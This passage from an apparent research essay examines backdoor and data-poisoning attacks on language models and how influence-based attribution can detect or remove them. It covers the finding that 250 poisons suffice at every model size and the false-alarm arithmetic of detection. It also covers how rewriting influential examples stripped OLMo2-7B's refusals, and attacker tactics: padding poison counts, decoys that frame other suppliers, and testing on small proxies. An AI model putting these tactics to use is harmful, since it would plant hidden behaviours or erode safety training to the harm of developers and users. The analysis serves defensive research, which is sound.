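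The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but it did not work with 100. Although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, poisoning it didn't take noticeably more documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

The experiments tested only three numbers of poisons, so the number required could still vary somewhat between 100 and 250. But other experiments found the same pattern. In one, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising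 the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Packing many poisons into each training batch made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, so poisons that share a step are partly wasted. If so, a poison's effect would depend on where the others fall in training, and scoring each document on its own would miss this.

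If 250 crude documents are enough, carefully optimised poisons save an attacker on the open web very little work. Even an influence method that halved the number would save only 125 documents, and calculating the influence might take more effort than writing those documents.

Optimisation helps an attacker more when they have limited access, such as a contractor who supplies a few fine-tuning examples. It may also help more when the poisons must look harmless, since a quality filter might easily catch a page of random tokens. The behaviour also matters, since writing gibberish is probably easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisons. They also did not show that their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how much it weakened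 depended on how the poisons had been mixed in. If optimised poisons lasted longer, that could be a better reason to use them than needing fewer of them.

### Finding 250 documents among a billion

When the number of poisons stays nearly constant, they make up a smaller share of the data as training sets grow. Suppose a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisons, and a tracing method finds all of them but also flags 0.1% of the clean documents. That produces about a million false alarms, so only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is a poison (a precision of 0.025%). A person reading one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to check them all.

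For half the flagged documents to be poisons, the method could flag at most one clean document in four million. The rates in the image experiments were far higher. In one test, Δ-Influence flagged about 6.6% of the clean photographs, and its precision reached 13% because 1% of the photographs were poisoned. In a test against a text attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd's method removed only 0.02% of the clean examples, but at that rate it would wrongly flag 200,000 documents in a billion.

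The false alarms matter much less when the goal is to repair the model. Deleting a million documents out of a billion removes only 0.1% of the data, and a model trained on the rest would probably be about as good, unless the false alarms were concentrated in one subject.

A second filter could also help. If it caught all the poisons and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean documents on the first list, about 1,000 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise to 20%. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes. Two methods that tend to flag unusual documents would probably make many of the same mistakes.

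The defender may not have to find every poison either. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, 250 poisons worked and 100 did not, so removing a random 60% might have been enough to stop the attack. However, an attacker who expected this could plant 625 documents so that 250 would remain. The number they would need rises quickly as recall improves:

| Share of poisons the defender removes | Poisons needed to leave 250 |
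|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 60% | 625 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |

Here better attribution could help the defender, because each improvement in recall forces the attacker to place more documents. Large numbers of similar documents are also easier to find by other means, such as a search for repeated phrases. But before training the defender has no bad output to trace, and removing the poisons afterwards would mean paying for a second training run.

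### Deleting influential examples or rewriting them

Someone who knows which examples are influential still has to decide what to do with them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compared several options on unpoisoned data. The main behaviour it studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

The researchers fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instructions and answers. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each example influenced the probability of abstaining on 300 separate questions. Then they took the 1,600 examples that most supported abstention and the 1,600 that most opposed it. For each group, they tried four changes, training the model again from the same starting point each time:

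- deleting the examples;
- doubling their weight;
- replacing their answers with a refusal to answer;
- replacing their answers with a promise to help.

Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, which often looked no better than those from random examples. Some went in the wrong direction. Larger weights or more examples did not produce a reliable pattern. Rewriting the answers had much stronger effects in both directions, and these generally grew as the researchers rewrote more examples.

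The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained after the researchers replaced answers with refusals.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Supporting examples rewritten | Opposing examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

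Some of the extra abstentions were on questions the models should have answered, but overall accuracy stayed close to its original level. In all four models, rewriting influential examples raised abstention more than rewriting random ones.

Influence worked better here than in *Pick Your Poison*, where ranking by influence often did no better than picking at random. One possible reason is that errors in individual scores matter less with 1,600 examples than with two to nine. Another is that abstention is a broad behaviour that the model already learns from its training data, whereas a backdoor is new to it.

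A second experiment came closer to poisoning. The researchers ranked examples by their influence on OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests and replaced some of the answers with a promise to comply. The table shows the results on five safety tests, where a higher score is safer. The "influential" examples are those that most supported refusal.

| Safety test | Original data | Influential deleted | Random deleted | Influential rewritten | Random rewritten |
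|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 84.1 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 41.6 | 63.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 93.7 | 94.7 | 92.1 | 51.4 | 67.7 |
| TrustLLM | 76.3 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 44.5 | 57.3 |
| WildJailbreak | 79.2 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| Do Anything Now | 69.3 | 66.7 | 64.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 |

Deleting the examples that most supported refusal did less damage than deleting random ones on all five tests, the opposite of what the influence scores predicted. Rewriting examples did far more damage than deleting them. Compared with rewriting random examples, rewriting those chosen by influence did clearly more damage on three tests, almost the same on WildJailbreak, and less on Do Anything Now.

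This favours attackers less than it first seems to. Attackers can rewrite examples, while defenders usually delete them, but the study's failed deletions are weak evidence about whether deleting poisons works. Thousands of ordinary examples can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so removing 1,600 leaves many others that teach the same thing. A planted backdoor may have no source other than the poisons, and retraining without them has often removed it.

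Defenders can also rewrite the influential examples. When the researchers replaced the answers in these examples with refusals, the WildJailbreak score rose from 79.2 to 88.0, but the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 51.6 to 25.2. Rewriting may be harder for a defender, who has to write the right answer to each request, than for an attacker, who may only need answers that are wrong in a consistent way.

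Against a backdoor, a defender could keep the trigger in each flagged request and restore the normal answer. This might teach the model to ignore the trigger even if the defender missed some of the poisons. The study did not test this or any other use of rewriting against poisons.

The same study gives some support for the link between strength and visibility. Rewriting examples to encourage abstention raised their influence scores, most of all for examples that had previously opposed abstention, so a defender using the same measurement could notice such edits. But the attacker might not need influence scores to choose which examples to edit. For edits that discouraged abstention, choosing examples whose internal activations suggested an unanswerable question worked about as well as choosing by influence, though the effect didn't last as long on OLMo2-1B.

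*From Reweighting to Rewriting* also cites a data-filtering study by Rosser and Lee as evidence that influential examples can be little better than random ones when the intervention only changes their weight. One commenter disagreed with part of that study, reporting that removing bold formatting from the right training data did help. The commenter's quick replication didn't reproduce one of the original results, so it is only weak evidence that the choice of examples mattered.

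### Attackers can manipulate the scores

The defender's advantage also depends on influence scores that other people may want to distort. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a setting where a developer pays data suppliers according to the influence of their examples. It shows that a dishonest supplier could raise their payments to roughly two to six times the honest level by making small changes to real examples. One attack used models trained on similar data. Another needed only the target model's answers, and worked because examples that a model fits badly tend to have high influence.

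Whoever trains the model can also manipulate influence scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, trained simple classifiers that had nearly normal accuracy but gave misleading influence scores. Depending on the dataset, they could individually move 64% to 88% of the examples they tried to the top of the ranking while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. They also proved that the scores of some examples can't be manipulated, whatever model the trainer produces.

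This second kind of manipulation matters most to someone who audits another company's model. A defender who trained their own model needs to worry about it only if someone has tampered with the training process. The suppliers in Wang and colleagues' experiments are closer to data poisoners because they control only some of the examples, although they want high scores and a poisoner would usually want low ones.

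A poisoner could still add decoys that get high influence scores. Suppose nine poisons stand out from a million clean examples, and the attacker adds 100 decoys that score even higher. The defender would have to flag 109 examples to catch all nine poisons, and only 8% of them would be poisons. Deleting all 109 would hardly affect the model. But if the decoys imitated another supplier's data, the defender might blame that supplier.

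More accurate attribution would expose decoys that exploit an error in the estimate, but not decoys that really have a large influence on the bad output, because their high scores would be correct. So an attacker who knows the defender's method can make attribution less useful as evidence of guilt, even when the defender can still use it to decide what to delete.

### What each side pays

Computing time favours the attacker when they have only a small model to fine-tune. At three minutes each, the 1,500 short runs in the main SAILS tests would take about 75 hours on one processor. An attacker who uses influence estimates instead can score 900 candidates and test only the best few sets.

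A defender, too, can usually search fine-tuning data with little compute. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* needed between 14 minutes and three hours to compute its influence scores. Searching pretraining data takes much more. A single pass of pretraining processes every document and calculates gradients, and scoring each document separately repeats at least that much work. A full search may therefore take about as much compute as another pretraining run, not counting any retraining to remove the poisons.

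The defender can reduce this computation by searching only documents from sources they don't trust, or by using a smaller proxy model to calculate the scores, as Coalson and colleagues did for toxic text. Rankings transferred between models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which suggests that a proxy could work for other behaviours too. The defender could also store compressed gradients and reuse them when another bad output appears.

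MAGIC needs several training runs' worth of computing for each measurement, which is hard to justify for a large language model. An attacker who wants metagradients faces a similar problem, but can use a smaller proxy model and needs only one set of poisons.

For pretraining, the attacker's tests also take a lot of compute, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest a way to reduce it. The same number of crude poisons worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the smallest model took less than a four-hundredth of the compute of the largest. An attacker could test how many poisons are needed on the small model and expect a similar number to work on the large one. But the experiments did not include optimised poisons, which may depend more on the particular model used to make them.
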